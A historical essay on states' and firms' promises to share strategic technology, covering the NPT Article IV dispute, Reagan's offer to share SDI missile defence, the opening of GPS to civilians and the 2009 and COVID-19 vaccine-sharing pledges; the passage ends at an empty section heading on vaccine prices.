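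The text does not fully support either Iran or Britain. Article IV has a condition, so Iran's claim fails. But the article does not mention enrichment, and a country that enriches uranium for power stations under inspection does not violate the ban on weapons. Britain's position is stronger if it means that no supplier has to sell anyone an enrichment plant. In 1947 British officials found a similarly narrow and defensible reading of the secret promise to Belgium.

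Other countries argued about export controls. China called for an end to excessive restrictions. Cameroon proposed that any measure limiting the right to peaceful use should need a justification under the treaty and periodic review by its members. This would have given the beneficiaries a way to challenge a supplier's refusal, which they have never had. Canada replied that export controls are not "undue constraints" and that they make peaceful trade easier. Norway and Japan took much the same view.

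The conference agreed on none of it. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier condemnation of the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president did not submit the final draft for adoption. The draft still contained general language about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that another dispute might have prevented agreement if the one over Iran had not.

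This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. *A Broken Bargain*, from the British think tank BASIC, argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's linked obligations as separate. The debate on Article IV partly supports this, since the suppliers discussed access to technology but hardly mentioned the disarmament that they or their allies had promised in the same treaty. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still listed peaceful uses among the treaty's unresolved divisions. The members will next review the treaty in 2031. Until then, Article IV keeps its 1968 wording, and each supplier decides what exchange is possible.

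## Reagan's offer to share missile defence with the Soviet Union, 1983 to 1987

Eisenhower had offered other countries reactors that already worked, though not yet cheaply, but thirty years later Reagan offered the Soviet Union a technology that nobody had invented. In his *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security*, Reagan (1983) announced a search for a way to stop nuclear missiles in flight. Days later he told an interviewer that a president "could offer to give that same defensive weapon" to the Soviet Union to prove that the missiles were no longer needed. The Nuclear Museum, which reports the remark, notes that the speech had surprised many of his advisers.

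The search became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Talking points published by the State Department describe several layers of defence: one to hit missiles just after launch, another to hit warheads as they coasted through space, and a last one near the targets. The candidate weapons included lasers, particle beams and small interceptor rockets, some of them in orbit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had limited the United States and the Soviet Union to a few interceptors at one site each, which left both open to retaliation. Much of SDI's technical work was secret, although the programme itself was public.

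Missile defence can also help an attacker. A country that strikes first may destroy most of its rival's missiles, and even an imperfect defence might then stop the few that survive. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, said he feared this. Reagan thought the fear was genuine and offered to share the defence to address it.

### Geneva, November 1985

At their first summit, in Geneva, Reagan told Gorbachev that any defence that worked would be "available to all". He said Soviet scientists could visit American laboratories to check that the research was defensive. According to the American record of the session, Gorbachev replied that the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. He said he would open laboratories only after both countries had banned space weapons, because he wanted to prevent these weapons, not watch the Americans develop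 them. He also thought that a weapon able to hit missiles from orbit could also hit targets on the ground.

At one point Gorbachev asked, with some emotion, why Reagan would not believe his assurance that the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan answered that no one could tell the American people to rely on personal faith instead of a sound defence. This was a good answer, but it applied equally to his own promise to share missile defence, since Gorbachev could hardly have asked Soviet generals to trust that some future president would hand over the technology.

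### Ten criteria for sharing

Reagan made the same promise in private. In February 1986 he reminded his senior officials of the principle of sharing SDI once it was ready to deploy, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). The officials still had no plan for sharing it. That June the national security adviser, John Poindexter, listed the need to "figure out a way to share the benefits" with the Soviets among the government's tasks, in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared in the National Security Council*.

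Reagan's guidance, which Poindexter circulated after a meeting on June 12, was more definite. Each side would invite the other to watch its tests, and if either side's system worked, that side would share the system itself. The eventual goal, as the State Department's editors quote it, was to share with "all responsible nations of the world".

The first detailed proposal came from Reagan's science adviser, George "Jay" Keyworth, who suggested in December 1985 that the two countries jointly control defences in space. Keyworth's files also contain an earlier CIA paper, apparently on the same idea, that an official had written with "Jay". The two left out a paragraph on the technology of joint control because it would confuse the reader. "Our basic point is that this is a political proposal," the official explained in a cover note quoted in the State Department's *SDI and Strategic Modernization*.

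An interagency group then looked at the technology. Poindexter, in *Interagency Study on Sharing Strategic Defense Benefits with the Soviets*, told Reagan in July 1986 that Keyworth's scheme was unsuitable. The Soviets might secretly stop the defence from working, or learn enough to develop countermeasures. The group had drawn up ten criteria for judging other schemes. Among other things, a scheme had to:

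- show credibly that the United States was not seeking superiority;
- be consistent with American technology transfer policy;
- give both sides access to technological advances "where appropriate";
- be invulnerable to circumvention or countermeasures;
- protect American intelligence sources and methods.

The first of these was the whole purpose of the offer, and the others made it very hard to achieve. American technology transfer policy was largely designed to keep advanced equipment from the Soviet Union. Unless Reagan changed that policy, a plan to give the Soviets the world's best sensors and computers would fail at once.

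Invulnerability was a still harder test, because SDI's designers could not promise it even for a system that was not shared. A technical memorandum of July 14, in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron July 1986 (3)* (1986), reported that very simple attacks would destroy the laser stations in the early designs. Taken literally, the criteria ruled out any sharing of the system itself. They may not have been intended to end the idea, though, since Poindexter promised Reagan a "far-reaching and creative" search for alternatives.

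### The letter of July 25, 1986

Reagan put the offer to Gorbachev in a letter that the White House announced but described as private, according to the Reagan Library (1986). Poindexter, in *Paper on Restraints Associated with Your Proposal on Strategic Defense*, later restated its terms for American negotiators:

1. Through 1991, both sides would limit themselves to the research, development and testing that the ABM Treaty permitted.
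2. After that, a side that wanted to deploy an advanced defence would offer a plan for sharing its benefits and for eliminating both sides' offensive ballistic missiles.
3. The two sides would negotiate over the plan for no more than two years.
4. If they had not agreed by then, either could deploy alone after giving six months' notice.

Reagan was prepared to sign such a treaty immediately, but the fourth step was a generous exit clause. The treaty would have required the United States only to offer to share and then wait before deploying. A later president could have proposed terms the Soviets were sure to refuse and deployed alone two and a half years later. The letter also did not define the "benefits" to be shared.

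The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had suggested making the promise conditional on eliminating ballistic missiles. According to Poindexter's *Why We Can't Commit to Eliminating All Nuclear Weapons Within 10 Years*, Weinberger argued that it made no sense to share a defence with a country that kept large numbers of missiles to defeat it. The argument is reasonable, but the condition meant that the Soviets could get a share only by giving up the core of their nuclear forces.

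The waiting period barely constrained the United States. When Weinberger's aide Richard Perle complained that it would reduce SDI to a bargaining chip, Rodman advised Poindexter in *Gorbachev Letter* to tell Congress that the government had not pledged to delay SDI "in any sense". The dates matched the schedule officials expected anyway and might even be too early.

They were much too early, according to the July 14 memorandum. It estimated that no new SDI technology could credibly be in place in less than 13 to 15 years. All the beam weapons under study needed to improve roughly a millionfold or more. Many designs required putting 50 to 100 million pounds of equipment into orbit, which would cost $150 billion to $300 billion at the space shuttle's recent prices. Reagan had to leave office in January 1989, so the decision to share would have fallen to another president at least ten years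 later.

In a September letter published by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev replied that the plan was a roundabout way for the Americans to gain military superiority.

### Reykjavik, October 1986

The two men met again in Reykjavik, Iceland, on October 11 and 12. On the first afternoon Reagan repeated that he would sign a treaty to share missile defence. He also recalled the American offer of 1946 to put nuclear weapons under international control, without mentioning that the United States would have kept its own weapons until the controls were working.

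As the session ended, Reagan suggested that each country pursue its own solution. If the Soviet one proved better, he said, "they can give us theirs". Gorbachev said he was sorry, but he could not take the idea of sharing seriously. According to the American record of the afternoon, he pointed out that the United States was unwilling to give the Soviets oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories". He said it would take "a second American Revolution" for the United States to share its advanced technology, and he did not expect one. Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev replied that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

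Gorbachev was judging Reagan's promise to share SDI by how the United States had handled much less sensitive technology. One could object that the Americans would have received far more for SDI than for a milk factory, since the Soviets would have given up their ballistic missiles. Reagan came close to making this argument the next morning when, according to the American record, he said the United States would share "out of our own self-interest", because a technology that everyone had would threaten no one. But his successors would have had to agree, and some of his own officials did not. One of the secret July criteria, on technology transfer, supported Gorbachev's guess, though he could not have known about it.

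Gorbachev told Reagan that the Soviet Union would not build a comparable defence and would respond to SDI in a different, "asymmetrical" way. He therefore had little use for the technology, so the promise to share it gave Reagan little bargaining power.

The Reykjavik summit failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused, as the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986) shows. The last text Reagan read out would have let each side deploy defences after ten years, unless they agreed otherwise, but would not have required either side to share them.

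Reagan nevertheless described the offer to Americans on television the following evening. According to RRCHNM's *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986), he said that if SDI proved practical, both sides would eliminate their offensive missiles, "and then we would share the benefits of advanced defenses". That order would have been risky for the Soviets, who would have given up their best leverage before they received anything. Reagan's guidance in June had been fairer to them because it linked each stage of deployment to actual cuts in missiles.

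### Thresher Rain and the software problem

Reagan returned to the idea of sharing missile defence in early February 1987, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. He now proposed an "international SDI" that would shoot down any ballistic missile, whoever had launched it. Weinberger remarked that sharing "has always scared the pants off some". Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, expected the Soviets to pack the controlling body with people they could influence. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US military officer, said the proposal would need "a new order of negotiation".

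George Shultz, the secretary of state, reminded the group that the government was offering "the benefits of SDI, not the technology". He saw eliminating ballistic missiles as the way for the whole world to share those benefits. By this time American officials were using the word "share" for at least four different offers.

| What the Soviets would get | Who proposed it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
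| Access to American research and tests | Reagan, 1985 and 1986 | Gorbachev wanted to ban the weapons, not inspect them |
| The working system | Reagan, June 1986 | It conflicted with technology transfer policy |
| Part of the control over a common system | Keyworth, 1985; Reagan, 1987 | The Soviets could disable it or learn to defeat it |
| A world without ballistic missiles | Shultz, 1987 | The Soviets would have received no defence |

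Officials were already studying the question in secret. Frank Carlucci, Poindexter's successor, told Reagan that month in *Sharing the Benefits of Strategic Defense* that the government had begun a study called Thresher Rain the previous summer to support the July letter. The first phase covered broad options and the criteria for judging them. The second, then under way, was assessing the technical costs, benefits and risks of each option. Separately, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was taking a quick look at international control and comparing it with the Baruch Plan. The agency was to assume that the Soviet political system and its aims would stay the same.

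Carlucci outlined a system of sensors and interceptors in space under an international body. The system would fire at every ballistic missile but not at peaceful space launches. Countries would keep control of their ground-based defences. The international body could launch test missiles to check that nobody had rigged the system.

To rely on such a system, the Soviets would have had to know that it would stop American missiles as well as their own. Tests could have given them only limited assurance. For example, a programmer might have hidden an instruction to ignore missiles from a particular patch of ocean, and only a test launched from there would have exposed it. Carlucci therefore expected the Soviets to need access to the computer programs and command functions.

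But the same access would have helped the Soviets develop countermeasures. In the middle of a missile's flight, a defence has to distinguish real warheads from decoys, a problem the July 14 memorandum described as unsolved after thirty years. If the Americans had solved it, the Soviets would have wanted to examine the solution before trusting the system, and could then have built decoys to fool it. Carlucci warned that even the verification tests would reveal useful data. The system would also have depended on American early-warning satellites, so the Soviets would have learned how the United States detected launches.

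It was therefore hard for the Americans to make the system trustworthy while protecting its secrets. Inspection had raised a similar problem in the talks on the Baruch Plan.

Weinberger's condition would have eased the problem but not solved it. A country with no missiles gains little from knowing how to get past a shield, but Reagan wanted the shield partly as insurance against cheating. A Soviet government that had hidden some missiles and studied the software would have had the best chance of getting them through. Carlucci recommended continuing both studies, and Reagan approved.

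### Whether Reagan meant it

Reagan probably meant his offer to share missile defence. He pressed the idea on sceptical officials in closed meetings, where he had little to gain from pretending. Shultz recalled in his memoirs that when Reagan finished defending SDI at Geneva, Gorbachev told him, "I can see that you really mean what you say." Gorbachev was referring to Reagan's belief in missile defence, however, and continued to doubt that the United States would share it.

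Reagan also saw tactical advantages. He told the February meeting that an international SDI would take the programme "out of the bargain", so the two countries could reduce their missiles without the Americans giving it up. He added that he would love to see Congress try to cut its funds. Reagan was willing to share the shield but would not let the Soviets stop him from building it. He answered "Hell no!" when Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement.

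The United States never built the missile defence Reagan proposed. It later built a much smaller one, placing its first long-range interceptors in Alaska in 2004, but it had never signed a treaty to share a defence. Even if Gorbachev had accepted the July letter, neither side would have had to offer a plan for sharing before 1992, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

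## GPS: a military system opened to civilian users, 1973 to 2000

In September 1983, six months after announcing the search for a missile defence, Reagan offered to share another American military space technology, the Global Positioning System (GPS), and this time other countries got it. GPS is a constellation of satellites, built by the U.S. Defense Department, whose radio signals let a receiver calculate its position. Anyone in the world can use it free of charge.

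The Pentagon planned for civilian GPS users in 1973. Many accounts instead trace civilian access to September 1, 1983, when Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. Nextgov's *How a 1983 Plane Crash Helped Speed Up Civilian Use of GPS* (2014), for example, says Reagan responded by bringing civilian use forward. The system became available to civilians later than Reagan had said it would.

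### The plan of 1973 and 1974

Before GPS, civilians had won access to another military navigation system, Transit. The Navy designed its satellites so that missile submarines could find their position, and coded the signals to keep outsiders from using them. It released the codes in 1967 under civilian pressure, according to *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System* (McLaughlin 1997), a study by a naval officer. By 1983 Transit had nearly 39,000 users, only 800 of them military.

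On April 17, 1973, Deputy Secretary of Defense William Clements ordered the services to merge their plans for a better system. In his memorandum, quoted in The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS*, he told the new joint office that "civil user needs should be considered" in designing the equipment on the satellites. The GPS Joint Program Office followed this instruction in its *NAVSTAR Global Positioning System Program Management Plan* (1974), under which each satellite would broadcast a protected signal for the military and another "in the clear" for both military and civil users.

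The plan was unclassified because the office had left out a secret section on threats to the system. The Space Review reports that the classified parts of the programme were the expected accuracy and aspects of the military signal's encryption. The accuracy cannot have been closely guarded in 1974, since the plan lists expected measurement errors in metres and explains how to convert them into position errors. GPS was therefore only partly secret. Civilians could not use the best signal, but they could find out that the system was coming, roughly how it worked and that one of its signals was for them.

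A design document doesn't bind anyone. The earliest public promise McLaughlin identifies is a Pentagon notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, in April 1981. The Pentagon promised that once GPS was operational, civilians everywhere would get the most accurate signal that national security allowed. It expected an accuracy of about 200 metres at first, but would review the figure every year and thought it might improve. Test satellites had been in orbit since 1978, so officials had good evidence by then that GPS worked. The 1974 plan is better evidence that they meant to share GPS before they knew whether it worked.

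### What Reagan added in 1983

On September 16, 1983, the White House (1983) announced that the United States was prepared to make GPS available to civilian aircraft "when it becomes operational in 1988". The announcement did not mention other users, accuracy, price or how long the service would last. *The Global Positioning System*, a RAND study for the White House (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), nevertheless lists it as an offer of free service. The study also calls it the first American pronouncement on civil use, but the 1981 notice came earlier.

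McLaughlin thinks the Pentagon had already made the decision and that the announcement was a chance to gain a political advantage over the Soviet Union. The decision does seem to have come first, but the announcement still made the promise firmer. Few people abroad read the Federal Register, whereas Reagan had now publicly offered GPS to the world's airlines in response to 269 deaths. A later administration would have found the offer embarrassing to withdraw.

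There is little evidence that Reagan's offer sped up civilian access. The government declared GPS ready for continuous civilian use in December 1993, five years after the date he had given. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had by itself delayed satellite launches by two years. Surveyors were using the unfinished system by the mid-1980s because they could wait for enough satellites to come into view.

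### Two signals from one satellite

A GPS receiver measures how long a signal takes to arrive from each satellite and multiplies the time by the speed of light, c. Its clock is cheap, so every measurement contains the same unknown timing error, b. If the receiver is at x and satellite i is at a known position sᵢ, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b.

A GPS receiver has to solve for four unknowns, the three coordinates of its position and its clock error, so it needs signals from four satellites. Because the receiver transmits nothing, any number of people can use GPS without interfering with one another. However, the system's owner cannot cut off individual users as a telephone company can, and can treat users differently only through the signals it broadcasts.

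A GPS receiver times a signal by lining up the satellite's pattern of pulses with its own copy. The civil pattern runs at about a million pulses a second and repeats every thousandth of a second, which makes it easy to find. The military pattern runs ten times as fast and repeats once a week. Each military pulse is about 29 metres long, compared with 293 metres for a civil pulse, so the receiver can measure distance more precisely. The satellites also broadcast the military pattern on a second frequency, which helps a receiver correct for delays in the upper atmosphere. From January 1994 the Pentagon encrypted the military signal to keep others from using it.

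The design let the Pentagon share one service and withhold another from the same satellites. It also gave civilians some protection without any negotiation, because military receivers usually found the civil signal first and used it to locate the military one. Switching off the civil signal would therefore have caused trouble for American forces too. Pace and colleagues recommended in 1995 that the Pentagon buy receivers that could find the military signal directly.

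The Pentagon thought the civil signal was still too accurate, so on March 25, 1990, it turned on Selective Availability, which deliberately added errors to the signal's timing information. A timing error of 100 billionths of a second makes a satellite appear about 30 metres nearer or farther away. With the feature on, civilians could rely on an accuracy of only about 100 metres, while military users had 20 metres or better.

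The Pentagon turned Selective Availability off within months. American forces in the Gulf War had too few military receivers and hurriedly bought more than 10,000 commercial ones, which the added errors would have made less useful. The Pentagon restored the errors in July 1991 and removed them again for the American operation in Haiti in 1994. According to McLaughlin, it switched off a measure meant to protect its troops just when they were in danger because it thought neither opponent could use GPS against them. Even so, the feature protected American forces in neither operation, because the Pentagon had to suspend it so that they could use their commercial receivers accurately.

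Civilians also learned to remove the errors that the Defense Department deliberately added to the signal. A receiver at a precisely surveyed spot can compare its true position with the one GPS gives, then broadcast the correction to other receivers nearby. One company claimed an accuracy of about 40 centimetres. In January 1996 the Coast Guard, then part of the Transportation Department, declared its own correction service for American harbours operational, with errors under 10 metres.

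### How the commitment hardened

Foreign governments were reluctant to replace their ground beacons with satellites that the American military controlled. The United States tried to reassure them with a series of commitments, many made to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel.

| Date | Commitment | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Free worldwide service for civil aviation from 1993 | Guaranteed for only ten years |
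| 1992 and 1994 | Free service for the foreseeable future, with six years' notice before ending it | Depends on funding |
| 1996 | Free service for all peaceful users, and an end to Selective Availability within a decade | A later president can replace the policy |
| Fiscal year 1998 | A statutory duty to provide the service free of direct fees | Congress can change the law |
| 2004 | Agreement with the European Union on open civil signals without direct fees | Covers fees and access, not a permanent supply |

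In *Sharing Benefits of the Global Navigation Satellite System* (1996), Huang argues that the 1994 exchange of letters with ICAO contained legal commitments, but the wording makes this doubtful. The letters expressed a mutual understanding "in lieu of an agreement", while Russia's letters about its rival system, Glonass, stated that they would constitute an agreement. When the United States renewed its offer in 2007, it described its undertakings as "political commitments" (U.S. Mission to ICAO, *ICAO Acknowledges U.S. Offer Continuing GPS Services*, 2008). The notice period was still valuable because it would have given a country that had dismantled its beacons time to build replacements.

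President Bill Clinton's policy of March 1996, published by SpaceNews, extended the promise from aviation to all peaceful civil, commercial and scientific uses. Under the policy, the president would decide each year from 2000 whether to keep Selective Availability. A 1995 Senate bill would have required the Pentagon to end Selective Availability by May 1996 unless it submitted a plan for denying GPS to enemies without hindering civilians.

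Congress then made the free service a legal duty. A section of the U.S. Code requires the secretary of defense to provide it continuously and worldwide. The *2019 Federal Radionavigation Plan* (2019), by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Transportation, traces that section to the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998. In a weaker provision of the Code, *Promotion of United States Global Positioning System standards*, Congress only "encourages" the president to do so. Congress had overridden the executive's promises on atomic energy to Britain in 1946 and to India in 1978, but it strengthened the promise on GPS. This made a practical difference because the statutory duty remained after later presidents replaced Clinton's 1996 policy, which the government's list of *Major GPS Policy Documents* now classes as historic.

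The 2004 agreement, which also covers Europe's Galileo satellite system, added obligations to foreign governments. The Office of Space Commerce's *GPS-Galileo Agreement* lists open access to civil signals and the avoidance of direct user fees among the agreement's binding commitments.

### Switching off the errors

Selective Availability ended a few minutes after midnight, Washington time, on May 2, 2000. The U.S. National Geodetic Survey compared a full day of readings before and after the change at a station in Erlanger, Kentucky. Ninety-five percent of the positions fell within 45.0 metres with Selective Availability on and within 6.3 metres with it off, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. The station used two frequencies to correct for the atmosphere, so an ordinary receiver would have been less accurate. The White House promised civilians accuracy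 of 20 metres or better in *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000).

Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, said that the secretary of defense had recommended the change. According to threat assessments, it would have minimal impact on national security. The military had also shown that it could deny GPS signals in a single region, so it could hinder an enemy's navigation without degrading everyone's.

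The timing surprised people in the industry, many of whom had expected the change in 2003 or 2004. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected their theories. Clinton might have wanted to discourage Europe from building Galileo, to win support at a conference on radio frequencies in Istanbul, or to help Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign. The magazine drily added one it had not seen online, that the military's study had found Selective Availability unnecessary.

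The military and European explanations can both be true. The Pentagon could give up Selective Availability because it had an alternative, and competition with Galileo may have determined the timing. *Deselecting Unavailability*, in Inside GNSS, reports that the head of NASA flew to a conference in Scotland on May 2 to tell the world, and Europe in particular, about the change. If the aim was to stop Galileo, it failed, because Europe built the system anyway.

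Even then, the Pentagon reserved the right to bring the errors back. In September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to its page on *Selective Availability*. Those satellites cannot add the errors, so the government cannot use them to break its promise, though it can still jam the civil signal in a war zone.

### Why the United States kept its word

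Sharing GPS cost the United States very little, because its forces needed the satellites anyway and additional users did not weaken the signal. The main drawback was that an enemy could use it too. Pace and colleagues found that GPS would make missiles such as the Scud only 20 to 25 percent more accurate, and that the degraded signal would provide most of this improvement. They worried more about cruise missiles, but Selective Availability was becoming a poor defence against those as well because corrections were widely available.

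The armed forces also benefited from civilian demand for GPS receivers. A 1975 study for the Pentagon estimated that military receivers would cost about $25,000 each, or $7,000 if the Pentagon bought nearly 100,000. In 1993 the Pentagon bought 13,999 for under $1,600 each. McLaughlin attributes much of the fall to the civilian market, but electronics were getting cheaper regardless, so his evidence does not show how much of the fall was due to civilian demand. But the commercial receivers used in the Gulf War were plainly useful, and American forces could buy them at short notice only because companies were already making them for civilians.

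Lobbying helps explain why the promise grew stronger, but not why the Pentagon made it, because there was no GPS industry in 1974. American manufacturers had organised by 1991, and by the mid-1990s civilian receivers outnumbered military ones by more than ten to one. Companies complained that the degraded signal forced them to spend billions of dollars a year on corrections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says*. When Clinton issued the 1996 policy, the manufacturers' council told Flight International that foreign customers could now invest with confidence.

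Competition also favored keeping GPS free and reliable. Russia did not degrade the civil signal from Glonass, and Pace and colleagues warned that charging for GPS or running it unreliably would encourage more rival systems. The United States wanted GPS to be the world's standard, but still needed foreign airlines, manufacturers and governments to adopt it. That need gave them the kind of leverage that Britain lost once the atomic bomb worked.

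Users could also detect a breach immediately. When Selective Availability ended, monitoring stations from Alaska to Antarctica recorded the change within a minute or two, and they would have detected a return of the errors just as quickly. But the ability to detect a breach did not guarantee a good signal, since the Pentagon had openly degraded it for most of the 1990s. It probably mattered more that sharing cost little and that the military had a separate signal, so the Pentagon could give civilians a useful service and still keep a better one for itself.

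## Pandemic vaccine pledges in 2009 and 2020 to 2023

Each dose of vaccine goes to one person, unlike a GPS signal, which any number of people can use at once. When factories can't make enough for everyone, a government that gives doses away has fewer for its own voters. Rich countries and drug companies nevertheless promised to share vaccines in the 2009 influenza pandemic and the COVID-19 pandemic. Much of the science was public, and the secrets were mostly in the contracts, which set the prices, the delivery dates and, in at least one case, the date on which the pandemic would count as over.

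### The influenza pledges of 2009

A new influenza strain, H1N1, spread around the world in the spring of 2009. Rich countries placed advance orders for virtually all the vaccine that manufacturers could produce, according to Fidler's *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (2010). By September, 85 of the 193 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had told the organization that they had no access to the vaccine, PBS (2009) reported.

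On September 17, 2009, the United States promised the WHO a tenth of its vaccine for developing countries. It had ordered 195 million doses, so the pledge came to nearly 20 million doses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. will donate 10% of swine flu vaccine to developing countries* (2009). Eight other countries made similar pledges, and two manufacturers had already offered a combined 120 million doses. The countries could give cash instead of vaccine, and the aim was to provide 300 million doses, Campbell reported for SciDev.Net.

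American regulators had licensed the vaccine two days before the pledge, so the donors knew that it worked but not how quickly factories could make it. Fidler notes that they pledged only after learning that the virus was mild and that one dose would protect an adult, which doubled the supply. The promise therefore seemed to require little sacrifice when they made it.

Within six weeks the pledge looked hard to keep. Manufacturers were about 10 million doses short of the 40 million the United States had expected by the end of October, according to KFF's *U.S. Won't Donate H1N1 Vaccine To Developing Countries*. On October 28 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, said that Americans at risk would come first. The Australian government told its manufacturer, CSL, to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States. Canada had bought from a Canadian company because it feared other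 governments would block exports.

WHO officials had expected the first donated doses to reach developing countries in late October or November. By mid-December donors had pledged 178.4 million doses and shipped none, according to CIDRAP's *Three Asian countries top list to get donated H1N1 vaccine*. In early January PBS (2010) found that no pledging country had yet delivered, even though France was cancelling 50 million of the 94 million doses it had ordered, and Germany and the Netherlands planned to sell their surplus. Canada eventually gave 5 million doses, bringing total pledges to 200 million (Scrip's *Canada gives 10% of its H1N1 vaccines to WHO*).

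The WHO eventually shipped about 78 million doses of H1N1 vaccine to 77 countries, roughly two-fifths of what donors had pledged. Part of the shortfall was harmless, because demand fell as the pandemic faded. The delay did more damage, because in many places the doses arrived after the worst of the outbreak. Afghanistan received 500,000 doses on February 22, 2010, one of the early deliveries listed in the WHO's *H1N1 Vaccine Deployment Update*, and the WHO declared the pandemic over that August.

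Fidler's explanation is that the WHO and developing countries had little leverage beyond "rhetoric about equity, justice, and solidarity". They did have virus samples, which manufacturers needed. In 2007 Indonesia had refused to share samples of H5N1 bird flu with the WHO because it expected no vaccine in return. Its refusal forced the WHO's members to start negotiating. But when H1N1 appeared, affected countries handed over their samples without asking for anything.

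The negotiations succeeded in 2011, a year after Fidler's article. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, manufacturers that use the WHO's influenza samples sign contracts to donate part of their output in a future influenza pandemic, or to reserve it at affordable prices. The contracts didn't apply to COVID-19, which is not influenza, so no manufacturer has yet had to honour one.

### Oxford's open licences

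In January 2020 Sarah Gilbert's team at Oxford University's Jenner Institute designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. That spring the university published a policy on its COVID-19 inventions, which an LSE blog post reproduces. The university's "default approach" would be to offer non-exclusive, royalty-free licences to anyone supplying products free, at cost or at a small margin. The offer would last as long as the pandemic, "as defined by the WHO". In April the institute's director, Adrian Hill, told the New York Times that he did not believe in exclusive licences during a pandemic.

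On April 30 Oxford announced a partnership with AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish drug company with little experience of vaccines. The licence took effect on May 17. Neither side published it, but a redacted supply agreement on the British government's Contracts Finder site confirms that the licence was exclusive.

Many people took this as a broken promise. James Love, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for access to medicines, said of the original pledge, "We actually thought they were going to do that." *Oxford's COVID vaccine deal with AstraZeneca raises concerns about access and pricing* (Hancock, 2020) quotes the remark and reports that Oxford changed course after the Gates Foundation urged it to find a large partner. But the word "default" in the pledge left room for exceptions. *How the 'Oxford' Covid-19 vaccine became the 'AstraZeneca' Covid-19 vaccine* (Garrison, 2020) points out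 that the policy seemingly allowed an exclusive licence if Oxford thought it necessary for global deployment. Garrison adds that Oxford may not have been free to act alone, since it reportedly shared ownership of the underlying technology with Vaccitech, a company Gilbert and Hill had founded.

Oxford had good reasons to want a partner. John Bell, the university's Regius Professor of Medicine, told Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic that Oxford had no experience of getting a vaccine approved by many regulators or of making one on the necessary scale (Bell (2024), in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir John Bell*). Talks with another company had produced draft terms in April but stalled, partly because the health secretary worried that doses made abroad might not be available in Britain when it needed them. The British government's interest in securing doses for Britain therefore helped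 decide who would make a vaccine intended for worldwide use.

The change probably increased the supply. Before AstraZeneca joined, the partners hoped to make "tens to hundreds of millions" of doses in 2021. By November of that year, AstraZeneca and its network had supplied more than two billion. It is less clear that the licence had to be exclusive. The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, had joined the project before AstraZeneca, and AstraZeneca could have offered further non-exclusive licences alongside its own network, as Garrison recommended at the time. But one patent scholar whom Hancock interviewed thought AstraZeneca might have demanded exclusivity as a condition of joining.

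### No profit "during the pandemic"

Oxford obtained a promise about price in place of open licences. It announced in April that both partners would operate without profit "for the duration of the coronavirus pandemic", covering only the costs of production and distribution (University of Oxford). AstraZeneca repeated the promise often. Knowledge Ecology International (2022), Love's organisation, records a version in which low- and middle-income countries would get the vaccine at no profit "in perpetuity".

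AstraZeneca's former research chief, Mene Pangalos, gave the inquiry a different account of the licence. He wrote in Pangalos (2024), *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Mene Pangalos*, that the company's duty after the pandemic extends only to low-income countries. The difference is large, because most of the world's poor live in countries the World Bank classes as middle-income. Outsiders could not settle which account was right, because Oxford and AstraZeneca had refused repeated requests to release the licence, even in redacted form.

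The condition for ending the promise was also hidden. In October 2020 the Financial Times obtained an agreement between AstraZeneca and Fiocruz, a Brazilian public research institute. Under it, the "Pandemic Period" would end on July 1, 2021, unless AstraZeneca, "acting in good faith", considered that the pandemic was continuing, according to The Hill's *AstraZeneca's no-profit pledge for vaccine has expiration date*. Oxford's policy had left that judgement to the WHO, but the Brazilian contract let AstraZeneca decide for itself when its promise ended.

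The date had a partly innocent explanation. Fiocruz's *Covid-19 Vaccine* says that Brazil expected to have learned to make the vaccine by July 2021 and would then need to buy nothing more from AstraZeneca. But this doesn't explain why the company should be the one to decide whether to extend the date. Outsiders also didn't know how many other contracts had similar terms.

AstraZeneca let the July date pass. In November 2021 it announced that it would start taking a modest profit on new orders, while still selling to developing countries at cost. The company argued that the virus was becoming endemic. The WHO did not end its global emergency until May 2023. Oxfam called the announcement a breach of the company's promises, noting that 98 percent of people in the poorest countries were not yet fully vaccinated. Oxfam understood that 75 middle-income countries would lose the no-profit price.

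AstraZeneca ended its promise earlier than the ordinary meaning of the wording allowed, but it kept the promise through the worst shortage. The company has supplied a little over three billion doses, about two-thirds of them before the change.

### What richer and poorer buyers paid

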